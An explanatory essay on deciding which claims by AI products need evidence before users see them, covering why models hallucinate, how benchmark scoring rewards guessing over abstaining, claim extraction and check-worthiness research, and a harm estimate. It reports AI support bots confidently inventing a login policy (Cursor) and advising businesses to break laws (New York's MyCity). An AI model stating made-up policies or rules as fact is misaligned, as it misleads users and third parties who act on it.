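# Which claims by an AI product need evidence before users see them

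## How a false statement reaches the user of an AI product

A language model is a computer program that continues the text it is given. Companies build products on such models, including customer-service assistants, search summaries and tools that draft contracts. The replies are fluent and mostly right, but some contain a hallucination, which is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Its wording does not distinguish it from the correct sentences around it. No builder can check every sentence before users see it, so someone has to decide which statements need evidence first. That decision depends on where false statements come from, how common they are, and where a check could catch them before the reply reaches the screen.

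Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve the word for confident wrong answers, which excludes hedged ones such as "I am not sure, but maybe". Product builders need a slightly wider definition that includes made-up answers that happen to be right. If a model makes up a refund deadline and it happens to be correct, that is still a problem because the model may give the next customer a wrong one.

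### Why language models hallucinate

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Pretraining, the first stage of building a model, adjusts it until its probabilities match a very large body of writing. This procedure does not label sentences as true. Many amounts could plausibly follow "your ticket cost", and the model can supply one even if it has never had access to the booking.

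Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models would make errors even if their training text contained none. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and try to separate the two. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold, which they set at one divided by the number of possible errors. The model's error rate as a writer then has a floor that depends on its error rate as a sorter:

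err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated statements that are wrong, and err_iiv is the share of statements that the sorter misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, and they argue that it is small after pretraining. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V| / |E| is close to zero. If the training text never mentioned someone's birthday, the sorter can only guess, so err_iiv approaches one half and the lower bound on err approaches 100%.

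The share of facts that appear exactly once in a body of text is a standard estimate of the share that never appears. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, attributes hallucinations to next-word prediction and expects them to last as long as models work that way. The proof above doesn't depend on next-word prediction; it covers any program fitted to the distribution of text, whatever order the words come out in. The proof seems to be the stronger account, but it applies only to a model straight out of pretraining. A program that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so later training could in principle remove hallucinations by teaching the model abstention, which means withholding an answer instead of risking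 an error.

Later training has reduced false statements somewhat, and Kalai and colleagues attribute those that remain to how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which labs compare models, award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. A model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance, and labs tune their models to rank well. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average minus 0.4, and "I don't know" would score higher. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks rescored so that they stop penalizing uncertainty, and doubt that a few extra hallucination tests would outweigh all the others. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes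 the same criticism of WildBench, a benchmark of real user chats scored on a ten-point scale, where "I don't know" can still score below a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

This part of the argument is based on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment that trains one model under two scoring rules. It also slightly overstates its case by treating rescoring as the only fix. Error rates have fallen considerably since 2025, so either the labs changed their own grading or other fixes work too.

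### Current error rates

Labs report error rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Some of these rates are the share of all claims that are wrong, though claims are hard to separate and count. Others are the share of replies that contain at least one wrong claim. The reply rate is normally much higher, and it rises with the length of the replies.

OpenAI reported error rates per claim and per reply for GPT-5.2, the model covered in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025). On prompts that imitated real ChatGPT conversations, 0.8% of claims were wrong, and 5.8% of replies contained at least one major error. The 5.8% is for the model with web browsing. Without browsing, the reply rate was 10.9%, according to Creative Collaboration (2026). If errors occurred independently, 0.8% and 5.8% would imply seven or eight claims per reply. This is only a rough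 guide to how the two rates relate, because errors probably aren't independent and the reply rate counts only major ones.

The published numbers for newer models are harder to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) tests the model on anonymised conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. A reply counts as wrong if it contains any error, and a second measure records whether the new model repeats the error the user flagged. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns against reading the results as error rates in ordinary use, because the test uses conversations that had already gone wrong. According to Newsroom America's report *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026), the cheaper GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor on the same kind of material, but "mistakes" could mean either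 false claims or replies that contain errors.

The hallucination figure in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, is a poor basis for an airline's planning. The post lists scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no unit. The scores appear among the alignment results, and elsewhere in the post OpenAI describes Astra as three times less likely to misstate its own capabilities, which is about the ratio of the two scores. The 4.2% therefore probably measures false statements about what Astra can do, such as "I can do that for you", rather than factual errors about the world. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that the post briefly showed 2% and 9.4% before the original figures returned. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the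 number of test items.

Comparisons between model generations have the same problem with units. In May 2026, OpenAI reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims for GPT-5.5 Instant than for GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. In August, OpenAI reported about 68% fewer replies with at least one factual error for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant on the same kinds of prompts, according to DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*. Multiplying the two improvements together would be a mistake because the first is measured in claims and the second in replies.

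Newer models don't always hallucinate less. In November 2026, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋*, summed up developers' experience of GPT-6.2 as unstable, with a higher hallucination rate. Some errors also start with the user. Creative Collaboration reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 pushed back on false premises 77.2% of the time in April, which means more than a fifth went unchallenged.

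Suppose a model's replies contained a major error one-tenth as often as GPT-5.2's. If an assistant used that model to answer 10,000 questions a day, about 58 of those replies would still contain a major error.

### An invented airline reply

Here is an invented example of what one such reply might look like. A bereaved passenger asks an airline's assistant about reduced fares and reads this:

> Many airlines offer bereavement fares. Your ticket cost $840. You can claim the reduced fare within 90 days of travel if the deceased was a close relative. You can book now and send the form later.

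The subject is not far-fetched, since Shao mentions a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, with legal consequences. The reply makes five claims:

1. "Many airlines offer bereavement fares" is a background fact.
2. "Your ticket cost $840" is an account number, in the sense of a figure from the customer's own records.
3. "You can claim the reduced fare within 90 days of travel" is a policy statement.
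4. "If the deceased was a close relative" is an eligibility condition.
5. "Book now and send the form later" is advice, and it takes for granted that the airline accepts the form after booking.

A model could have learned the first claim from many web pages. The price, however, is in a single booking record that should never have been in any training text. As with the unseen birthday, a model without access to the record can only guess a plausible amount. The 90 days and the close relative are intermediate cases. Training text contains many airlines' fare rules, so a model can give a deadline that is correct for a different airline.

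### From the question to the screen

The user of an AI product reaches the model through software that sorts the question, fetches material and lays out the answer. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches documents relevant to the question and the model answers from them. Many also use guardrails, which are rules or programs that block, change or redirect what goes into or comes out of the model. A false statement can enter or go uncaught at any of these stages, and each stage can include a check.

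| Stage | What happens | Where a check can sit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The passenger asks, perhaps with a wrong assumption built in | A form or prompt asks for the missing booking number or relationship |
| Routing | Software picks a path: model alone, account lookup or human agent | A rule sends every refund question to the path that has the fare rules |
| Retrieval | Software fetches fare rules and the booking record | A test confirms that the page is current and covers this ticket |
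| Generation | The model writes a draft | A template takes the price straight from the record, so the model never writes it |
| Output check | A checker, which may be a program, a model or a person, examines the draft | The checker compares claims with the fetched sources |
| Display | The interface shows the reply | The page withholds a failed claim, or links a claim to its source |
| User | The passenger reads and acts | The passenger opens the link, or the booking page asks for confirmation |

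A false statement can enter at retrieval, the stage people most easily mistake for a fix. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, cited as fact an April Fool's piece about microscopic bees powering computers, an example Shao opens with. The page was real but its content was false, so a checker that only compared the summary with its source could have passed the summary. In the airline's case, the equivalent is an old fare table still on the server. A check for such sources belongs at retrieval, before the model writes anything.

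The output check can miss confident errors if the builder uses only a general hallucination detector. Kim and colleagues used two models to re-evaluate 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, and found that the detection methods flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confidently wrong ones. Such a detector might well stop "I think it may be 90 days" but let through "You can claim the reduced fare within 90 days", which a passenger would act on. Comparing a stated fare with the $840 in the booking record doesn't depend on the answer's tone.

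### Why the choice belongs to the builder

Unlike an airline, the model's maker can retrain the model, change how it grades uncertainty, and read signals inside the network. Kim and colleagues found these signals more informative than the visible output for confabulations, which are errors that no rewording of the question corrects. Confabulations likely need outside knowledge or retraining. The other kind of error, which they call a semantic illusion, goes away under some rewording, and simple changes to the prompt can often fix it.

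For the ticket price, the outside knowledge is in the airline's database. Retraining wouldn't help much, because the next passenger has a different ticket and the fare rules may change next month. The airline also knows which replies lead someone to spend money and which of its documents settles a refund dispute. OpenAI has none of this information when it tests a model on general conversations. In a note to the launch post, it cautions that even production ChatGPT may give slightly different output from the tested versions, because the system prompts (the standing instructions that a product gives a model) and tools differ. OpenAI's scores describe an airline's assistant less closely, because the assistant has its own instructions and fare documents.

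A lower error rate from the maker leaves fewer errors for the airline's checks to catch, but the airline still has to work out which of the five claims to look up. To the maker, "many airlines" and "$840" are both plausible text, and only the airline has the record that shows whether $840 is correct.

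## What counts as a claim, and which claims are worth checking

The airline's software has to find the five claims in the reply before the airline can look them up. A claim is one statement in a model's reply that could be true or false and makes sense on its own. "Your ticket cost $840" comes close, though a checker would still need to know whose ticket it is. "We are sorry for your loss" is a courtesy that no record could show to be false.

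Wang, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, sort statements in model replies into factual claims, opinions, non-claims such as questions and commands, and a leftover class for lines like "As a language model, I cannot". The extraction prompt in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) counts opinions and predictions as claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, leave both out and keep only statements that someone could objectively verify. The narrower definition suits a product better because no source can settle, for example, whether a bereavement policy is generous.

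Instructions and fiction are harder to classify. "Send the form later" is a command, so it is neither true nor false, but it implies that the airline accepts late forms, which is a claim. In a short story about a grieving passenger, the passenger's name is not a claim, but if the story mentions a real airline's 90-day deadline, a reader may well take it as fact.

### Extracting claims from a reply

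Metropolitansky and Larson of Microsoft Research built Claimify, a method that takes a question and a model's answer and returns a list of claims. An ordinary program does the first step, and a language model does the rest.

1. The program splits the answer into sentences. Each sentence keeps the five sentences before it as context, and for the next step also the five after it.
2. The model drops what nobody could verify. It can discard a sentence, keep it or trim it. From a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it kept the number and cut the adjective. It judges each sentence three times, and the sentence goes on if at least two runs find something verifiable.
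3. The model looks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", a reader can't tell who, which policy or which year. If the question or the context settles the meaning, the model rewrites the sentence. The standard is whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading. If they wouldn't, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This happened to between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model.
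4. The model breaks the sentence into separate claims and restores missing context. In an answer about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark words that the model inferred, which are less reliable than words that were in the answer.

The last step matters because a checker gets the claim without the conversation around it. Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025), in *WILDCLAIMS*, give the example "It was released in 2010", which nobody can check without knowing that "it" is the first iPad. Here is the airline reply after the same treatment, done by hand:

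| In the reply | Claim to check |
|---|---|
| Many airlines offer bereavement fares. | Many airlines offer bereavement fares. |
| Your ticket cost $840. | [This passenger's] ticket cost $840. |
| You can claim the reduced fare within 90 days of travel... | [This airline] accepts claims for the bereavement fare within 90 days of travel. |
| ...if the deceased was a close relative. | [This airline] gives the bereavement fare [only] for the death of a close relative. |
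| You can book now and send the form later. | [This airline] accepts the bereavement form after booking. |

Two of these rows would cause trouble in practice. "Within 90 days of travel" could mean before or after the flight. If nothing in the conversation settled which, Claimify would drop the sentence. That makes sense when measuring an answer's accuracy, but the passenger would still read the sentence and might act on the wrong reading, so a builder should treat a sentence whose meaning can't be settled as a warning.

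A claim extractor can also miss advice. Claimify discarded a tip to use public transport instead of renting a car, because a recommendation doesn't state a fact. It would probably keep "You can book now and send the form later", which describes what the airline allows, but discard "Book now and send the form later", although a passenger would do the same thing after reading either one. A builder who uses this kind of extractor therefore needs an extra step that turns advice into the fact it depends on.

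### How well extraction works

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Human annotators had marked 63% of the 6,490 sentences as containing a factual claim. Claimify matched the annotators' labels on 91.8% of sentences, and the best of five earlier methods matched them on 81.6%.

A sentence can mix facts and opinions, so the researchers also scored the pieces of each sentence. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" contains two verifiable pieces and one opinion ("iconic"). A good extractor includes the numbers of stars and stripes and leaves out the opinion. Claimify handled 87.9% of pieces correctly, against 76.9% for the next best method, DnD. Claimify missed about one in eight verifiable pieces. DnD missed fewer but included about four-fifths of the unverifiable ones.

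Almost all of Claimify's claims (99.0%) followed from the source text. VeriScore, an extractor by Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), did equally well. In *VERISCORE*, they objected that earlier methods treat every statement as verifiable.

The extractors' results were closer for missing context. Suppose an answer says that, on a podcast about electric vehicles, John Smith supported government regulation, and the extractor returns "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare and wrongly mark the claim false. To measure this problem, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched the web for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. The outcome was good for about 81% of Claimify's claims and 78% to 79% of the other extractors' claims. Even with Claimify, nearly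 one claim in five lacked context that mattered or had evidence that fitted only the shorter version.

Most of Claimify's advantage comes from leaving content out. When Metropolitansky and Larson removed the step that drops unverifiable content, Claimify's F1 score on pieces fell from 83.7 to 54.4. (F1 combines the share of correct items a method finds with the share of its finds that are correct.) Removing the ambiguity step lowered the score to 75.9.

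The Claimify paper tests only one set of answers, all long and informational, and notes a gap that would affect an airline. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" has no ambiguous word, so Claimify may well pass it, but nobody can check it without a date. A statement of a fare rule has the same problem if the airline changed its rules last month.

### From presidential debates to model output

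Even a good extractor produces more claims than most builders want to check. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore extracts 23 claims from an average 14-sentence reply, and that verifying them takes about 60 searches and model calls. Researchers who want a shorter list usually borrow the term "check-worthy claim" from political fact-checking. It means a claim that someone judges worth verifying against an outside source.

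Hassan, Li and Tremayne (2015), in *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates*, wanted to help journalists choose which claims to check during a live debate. They sorted sentences into non-factual, factual but unimportant, and check-worthy, counting a sentence as check-worthy if the general public would want to know whether it was true. "He voted against the first Gulf War" met that test, unlike "Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant." Numbers were the strongest cue, appearing in 45% of check-worthy sentences and 6% of non-factual ones. The paper's summary says its classifiers reached 85% precision and 65% recall, but no single classifier in the results reached both. Of the sentences picked by the classifier with 65% recall, 69% were check-worthy.

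*A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 23,533 sentences from every presidential debate between 1960 and 2016. About 24% were check-worthy and 10% were factual but unimportant, such as "I was Governor of Georgia for four years". The rest, including opinions and promises, were non-factual. By then the task had become a research competition. *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab* (2018) describes the task as predicting which debate claims fact-checkers should look at first, since they can only get to a few.

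The British fact-checking charity Full Fact chose checkability as its criterion instead. In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) argue that software should leave importance to editors, because it is a judgement that changes with the news. They sorted sentences from political television into seven categories, including one for quantities and one for laws and rules. One example of a rule says which EU residents cannot claim Jobseeker's Allowance, a British unemployment benefit. The airline's "close relative" condition has the same form. Their classifier did well on quantities, with an F1 of 0.79, but found only 4% of the rules. It had just 78 rule sentences to learn from, and a current model would surely do better. Still, a filter that relies on numbers would pick out "$840" and "90 days" much more easily than "close relative".

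Wang and colleagues applied the idea to model output in 2023. They assumed that someone who asks a model a question wants to know whether every factual claim in the answer is true, so they counted 661 of the 678 claims in their data as check-worthy. They had picked fact-heavy replies that contained errors, which makes the share weak evidence about ordinary use, but a criterion that keeps 97% of claims filters out very little. They also graded how important each claim was to the reply and rated only 32 as less important. *MedFact* (2025) returned to newsroom criteria, using a prompt to judge claims in models' medical answers by their popularity, public interest, impact and timeliness.

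### Claims in real ChatGPT conversations

Joko and colleagues measured how often check-worthy claims appear in everyday use. They took WildChat, a collection of more than a million real conversations with ChatGPT, removed those that were not in English or that involved mathematics or code, and drew 3,000 of the rest at random. These contained 7,587 replies. They ran two extractors on every reply, a simple prompt that lists facts and a version of VeriScore. The prompt extracted 31,108 claims and VeriScore extracted 90,797, for a total of 121,905.

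Two of the researchers then judged 100 claims from each extractor, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement is reported as kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

| | Simple prompt | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per reply | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| Conversations with at least one claim | 45.1% | 79.0% |
| Sampled claims judged check-worthy by people | 40% | 64% |
| Agreement between the two people (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.58 |
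| Conversations with a check-worthy claim, conservative estimate | 18% | 51% |
| Conversations with a check-worthy claim, by automatic classifiers | 32–41% | 64–76% |

The conservative estimates assume that each conversation contained at most one claim. For the simple prompt, 45.1% of conversations had a claim and 40% of sampled claims were check-worthy, so about 18% of conversations had a check-worthy claim. The same calculation gives 51% for VeriScore. Real conversations contained about 10 or 30 claims on average, so the true shares are probably higher.

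The looser estimates come from running classifiers on all the claims. The most inclusive classifier labelled 92% of VeriScore's claims check-worthy, while people accepted only 64% of their sample, so it labels too many individual claims check-worthy. But a conversation with 30 claims counts if just one of them is check-worthy, so the 76% estimate may be about right for VeriScore.

Only a third of the users' messages asked for information. Creative writing made up 19% and editing 16%, and check-worthy claims were common there too. The most inclusive classifier found at least one in 41% or 58% of creative-writing replies, depending on the extractor. One user asked for a fake two-dollar lawsuit about being punched in an Ontario park, and ChatGPT based it on a "Torture Act" that does not exist. Another wanted a better freelancer profile and got text describing what various sales tools can do.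 A third asked how English knights and samurai would have got along in the 14th century, and the reply presented the Bushido code as part of that period.

A fake lawsuit can arguably cite a fake law, since the user asked for a fake and might not care whether the statute is real. A false claim in the profile is harder to excuse, because the profile's owner will show it to clients as true. If a passenger asks the airline's assistant to draft a complaint letter, the draft may cite a regulation, and the passenger will probably assume that the regulation exists. A builder who checks only the answers to factual questions would miss that citation.

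### Problems with check-worthiness as a filter

The number of check-worthy claims depends heavily on the extractor. Multiplying claims per reply by the share that people accepted gives about 1.6 check-worthy claims per reply with the simple prompt and 7.7 with VeriScore. But in Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, VeriScore extracted the fewest claims, with 7,420 against 12,406 for Claimify and 27,717 for DnD. A builder who estimates costs or false alarms from a single extractor's count could be wrong by a factor of four or five.

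People also disagree about which claims are worth checking. Allein and Moens (2020), in *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models*, cite a comparison of nine fact-checking sources covering the 2016 US debates. All nine picked only one of the 880 sentences. Allein and Moens also say that fact-checkers tend to choose claims they already suspect are false. FactCheck.org, for example, first asks the speaker for evidence and doesn't list the claims that hold up. A classifier trained on its choices partly learns which statements looked false to journalists. Allein and Moens doubt that check-worthiness is a suitable filter at all.

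Using language models does not resolve the disagreement. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) compared 12 models with a human annotator on claims from hateful and ordinary messages. The best model's agreement with the annotator was a kappa of 0.37 with three classes and 0.48 with two, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

Annotators agree more when the question is narrower and they have practised. Metropolitansky and Larson asked annotators only whether a sentence contained anything verifiable. The annotators' agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, rose from 0.44 when they first practised to 0.72 when they labelled the main set of answers. An airline could also write guidelines and train its staff on them, so disagreement alone is not a reason to give up on choosing which claims to check.

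The mismatch in criteria is more serious, because journalists ask what matters to the public, while a product has to consider what one user will rely on. By the public-interest test, "many airlines offer bereavement fares" ranks above "your ticket cost $840", because what one passenger paid matters little to the public. Full Fact would exclude the price for another reason. It leaves out personal statements such as "I can't save for a deposit" because no public source can confirm them. But the airline can check the price against its own booking record more easily than it can check anything else in the reply. Of *MedFact*'s four criteria, only impact clearly favours checking the price, and it is the one closest to the harm an error would do.

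### Correcting a small model with labelled examples

Builders could adapt a filter to different criteria if they could change its labels cheaply. Amatya, V and Setty (2026), in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, describe a method that might allow this. They developed it for a fact-checking startup that cannot afford to run a large model on every incoming claim and whose editors often change their minds about which claims are worth checking.

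A small model first gives the claim a score between 0 and 1. The software then finds the k most similar claims in a set that people have already labelled, works out how far off the model was on those, and adds the average error to the new score:

θ = ĉ + (1/k) · Σ (Yⱼ − ĉⱼ)

Here ĉ is the model's score for the new claim and ĉⱼ is its score for labelled neighbour j. Yⱼ is 1 if people judged that neighbour check-worthy and 0 if they didn't. Suppose the model gives "Your ticket cost $840" a score of 0.3. Its three nearest neighbours are other account figures that airline staff have labelled check-worthy. The model scored them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which is 0.7 too low on average, so the new claim's score rises by 0.7 to 1.0. Any claim that scores above 0.5 goes to a checker.

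On the 2016 presidential debates, the correction raised the F1 of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 0.57 to 0.76, averaged over both classes and weighted by their size. Before the correction, the model labeled 66% of sentences check-worthy, when the true share was 27%. GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 on the debates without the correction, well ahead of the corrected Gemma. The two were nearly equal on Amatya and colleagues' second dataset, from the 2024 CheckThat! contest, where the corrected Gemma scored 0.83 and the uncorrected GPT-5.2 scored 0.84. Amatya and colleagues describe the corrected small models as on par with large ones, which is true of this comparison on the second dataset but not on the debates.

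The labelled examples may matter more than the model. The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, was useless alone because it labelled nearly everything check-worthy. After correction it scored 0.72 on the debates, but averaging the neighbours' labels without the model scored 0.70. The correction can also go wrong when the neighbours are misleading. For example, it lowered the score of "I have no loans from Russia", which was check-worthy, from 0.30 to below zero. The method also gives each score a margin of error, but on the debates, margins that should have been right 95% of the time were right at most 65% of the time.

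The published prompt would work badly for an airline. It ranks personal stories and logistics as very low in check-worthiness, alongside greetings, so it would probably give low scores to the ticket price and the advice about the form. The airline would have to rewrite the prompt and replace the debate sentences with its own labelled claims. With three or five neighbours per claim, accuracy levelled off at around 1,500 to 2,000 labelled examples, which a few employees could produce in some weeks. Amatya and colleagues haven't tried the method on customer-service replies, so the airline would also need to set aside some of its labelled claims to test it.

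## What makes a wrong claim costly

For airline employees labeling claims for a filter, the harm a claim would do if it were wrong is a better basis than public interest for deciding which ones to check. That harm depends mainly on five factors: the size of the loss, whether anyone can undo it, how likely the user is to act on the claim, whether the user could notice the error before acting, and how many users receive the claim.

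### The five factors

Medicine already has scales for the size of a loss. The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts harm to patients into none, mild, moderate, severe and death. According to *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), severe harm covers outcomes that need life-saving or other major treatment and that shorten life or leave major lasting damage. This definition mixes size with permanence. Product builders do better to separate the two, because a company can reverse some losses. An airline can refund an overcharge months later, but it can't undo a passenger's missing a funeral.

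Medical scales also leave out money. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had physicians grade 4,249 possible actions in 100 medical cases and told them to ignore financial harm. An airline would have to define its own classes of harm, perhaps ranging from a wasted phone call to a missed trip.

Whether a user notices an error or acts on it depends as much on the user as on the sentence. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, point out that a hedged error the user notices and discounts differs from a confident one the user acts on, although annotators give both the same label. They offer a ten-question survey of how reliable people find a model's output, but they have not yet compared its scores with actual errors, so it can't show how often users catch one. A builder has to estimate that from what the user already knows.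 For example, a passenger can check a stated price against a receipt but has nothing to check a stated deadline against.

Together the factors give a rough estimate of the harm a claim does, supposing that it is wrong:

H = n · (1 − d) · a · L

Here n is the number of users who receive the claim, d is the share who notice the error, a is the share of the rest who act on the claim, and L is their average loss after the company has undone what it can. Suppose an airline's assistant says passengers have 90 days to claim a bereavement discount, but the real deadline is 30. If 200 passengers a month read this, 5% notice the error and 20% of the others file too late, 38 people lose the discount. At $150 each, the error costs passengers $5,700 a month. These numbers are invented, and a real airline would know n much better than d or a. Because L is an average, it can also hide one terrible outcome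 among many small ones, so it makes sense to look at the worst plausible case as well.

### Harm, likelihood of error and ease of checking

The estimate leaves out how likely the claim is to be wrong and how easily someone could check it. Both matter to the final decision, but they vary independently of harm:

| Claim | Harm if wrong | Likelihood of error | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual adult dose of a common painkiller | High | Low, because many texts give it | Easy, from the package leaflet |
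| A little-known researcher's birthday | Low | High | Hard, because few public records give it |
| This chest pain can wait until Monday | High | High | Hard, because it takes an examination |
| The price of this passenger's ticket | Modest | High without the booking record | Easy with the record |

A builder who chose what to check only by how likely a claim is to be wrong would check birthdays before drug doses, even though a wrong dose can do more harm. The error rates in system cards make this mistake more likely because they count both errors equally.

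*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) rates advice by multiplying the likelihood of harm by its severity, as many risk assessments do. "Likelihood" here means the chance that the user comes to harm after following the advice, so a correct statement can score badly on likelihood if the advice is dangerous for that user.

### Numbers

A wrong number usually looks as plausible as the right one. One medication order in Wu and colleagues' material is for 20 mg of prednisone, a steroid, daily for 5 days. If the dose were changed to 70 mg, or the duration to 9 days, it would still look like a prescription. A fare of $480 instead of $840 would look plausible too. Readers are more likely to notice a wrong name or a garbled sentence.

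The harm also depends on the direction of the error. If the reply gives a deadline that is too late, passengers who rely on it lose the whole discount. If the deadline is too early, most passengers just hurry, but someone who is already past the false date may give up a valid claim, and the airline will probably never hear from them.

Many numbers can be wrong without causing harm. An airline's assistant may misstate how many aircraft are in the fleet, and no passenger will do anything differently. A filter that sends every number to a checker would use some of the checker's time on claims like this.

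### Policy statements: Cursor's login rule

In April 2025 Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, began logging some users out when they switched between computers. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users who asked customer support about it received an email from "Sam" saying the logouts were expected behaviour under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email called "one device per subscription" a core security feature. Sam was a bot, and Anysphere, the startup behind Cursor, had no such policy. The cause was a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which relays a report from The Register.

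The loss was small for any one user. But programmers often work on several machines, so a one-device limit was a good reason to leave. They were also unlikely to notice the error, because the invented policy explained something that really was happening to them. A user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, and it spread quickly among developers.

Anysphere cofounder Michael Truell wrote "We have no such policy" on Reddit, refunded the developer who had raised the issue and had AI-written support emails labelled. The correction came about three hours after the false reply, according to CX Network, and by then people were threatening to cancel. Goldman mentions reports of actual cancellations, but none of these accounts includes a number, so the size of the company's loss is unclear.

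The company could have prevented this error by searching its own policies, which contained no one-device rule. The false claim was harmful and easy to check, so it deserved a check more than most claims do.

### Legal and eligibility rules: New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. The announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023), presented it as a pilot within MyCity, the city's new portal for public services. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages.

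Five months later reporters tested it. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a republished investigation from March 2024, documents answers like these:

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | No, once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
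| Are there limits on residential rent? | No | Yes, for the many rent-stabilized homes |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count toward the minimum wage |

The chatbot once answered the voucher question correctly, but when ten members of The Markup's staff each asked it separately, all ten got the wrong answer. A chatbot can repeat an error to everyone who asks, so it can misinform many more people than a clerk at one counter who misremembers a rule.

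Many of these errors would hurt someone who never saw the conversation. A landlord who turns away a voucher holder because of a wrong answer may eventually pay a fine, but the tenant loses the home first and never sees the answer, so can't check it. L in the estimate above has to include such losses, and the people who suffer them can't contribute to d.

The landlord is also quite likely to believe the answer. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, quotes Jevin West of the University of Washington on the "different level of trust" people give to government. Offenhartz also reports that the chatbot said a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites in it. Hardly anyone would have believed that, so it was probably less dangerous than the plausible answer about cash.

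Nobody has established how much damage the chatbot did. The Markup found it hard to know whether anyone had acted on the answers. The head of a restaurant association said that a business owner had alerted him to errors.

New York City kept the chatbot running and added warnings to its page telling visitors not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* reports that the chatbot answered yes when a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

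The chatbot stayed online until 2026, when a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. The city had taken it down by 4 February. In October the same administration proposed a rule that would require companies to offer customers a person to talk to and to stop their automated customer service systems from repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

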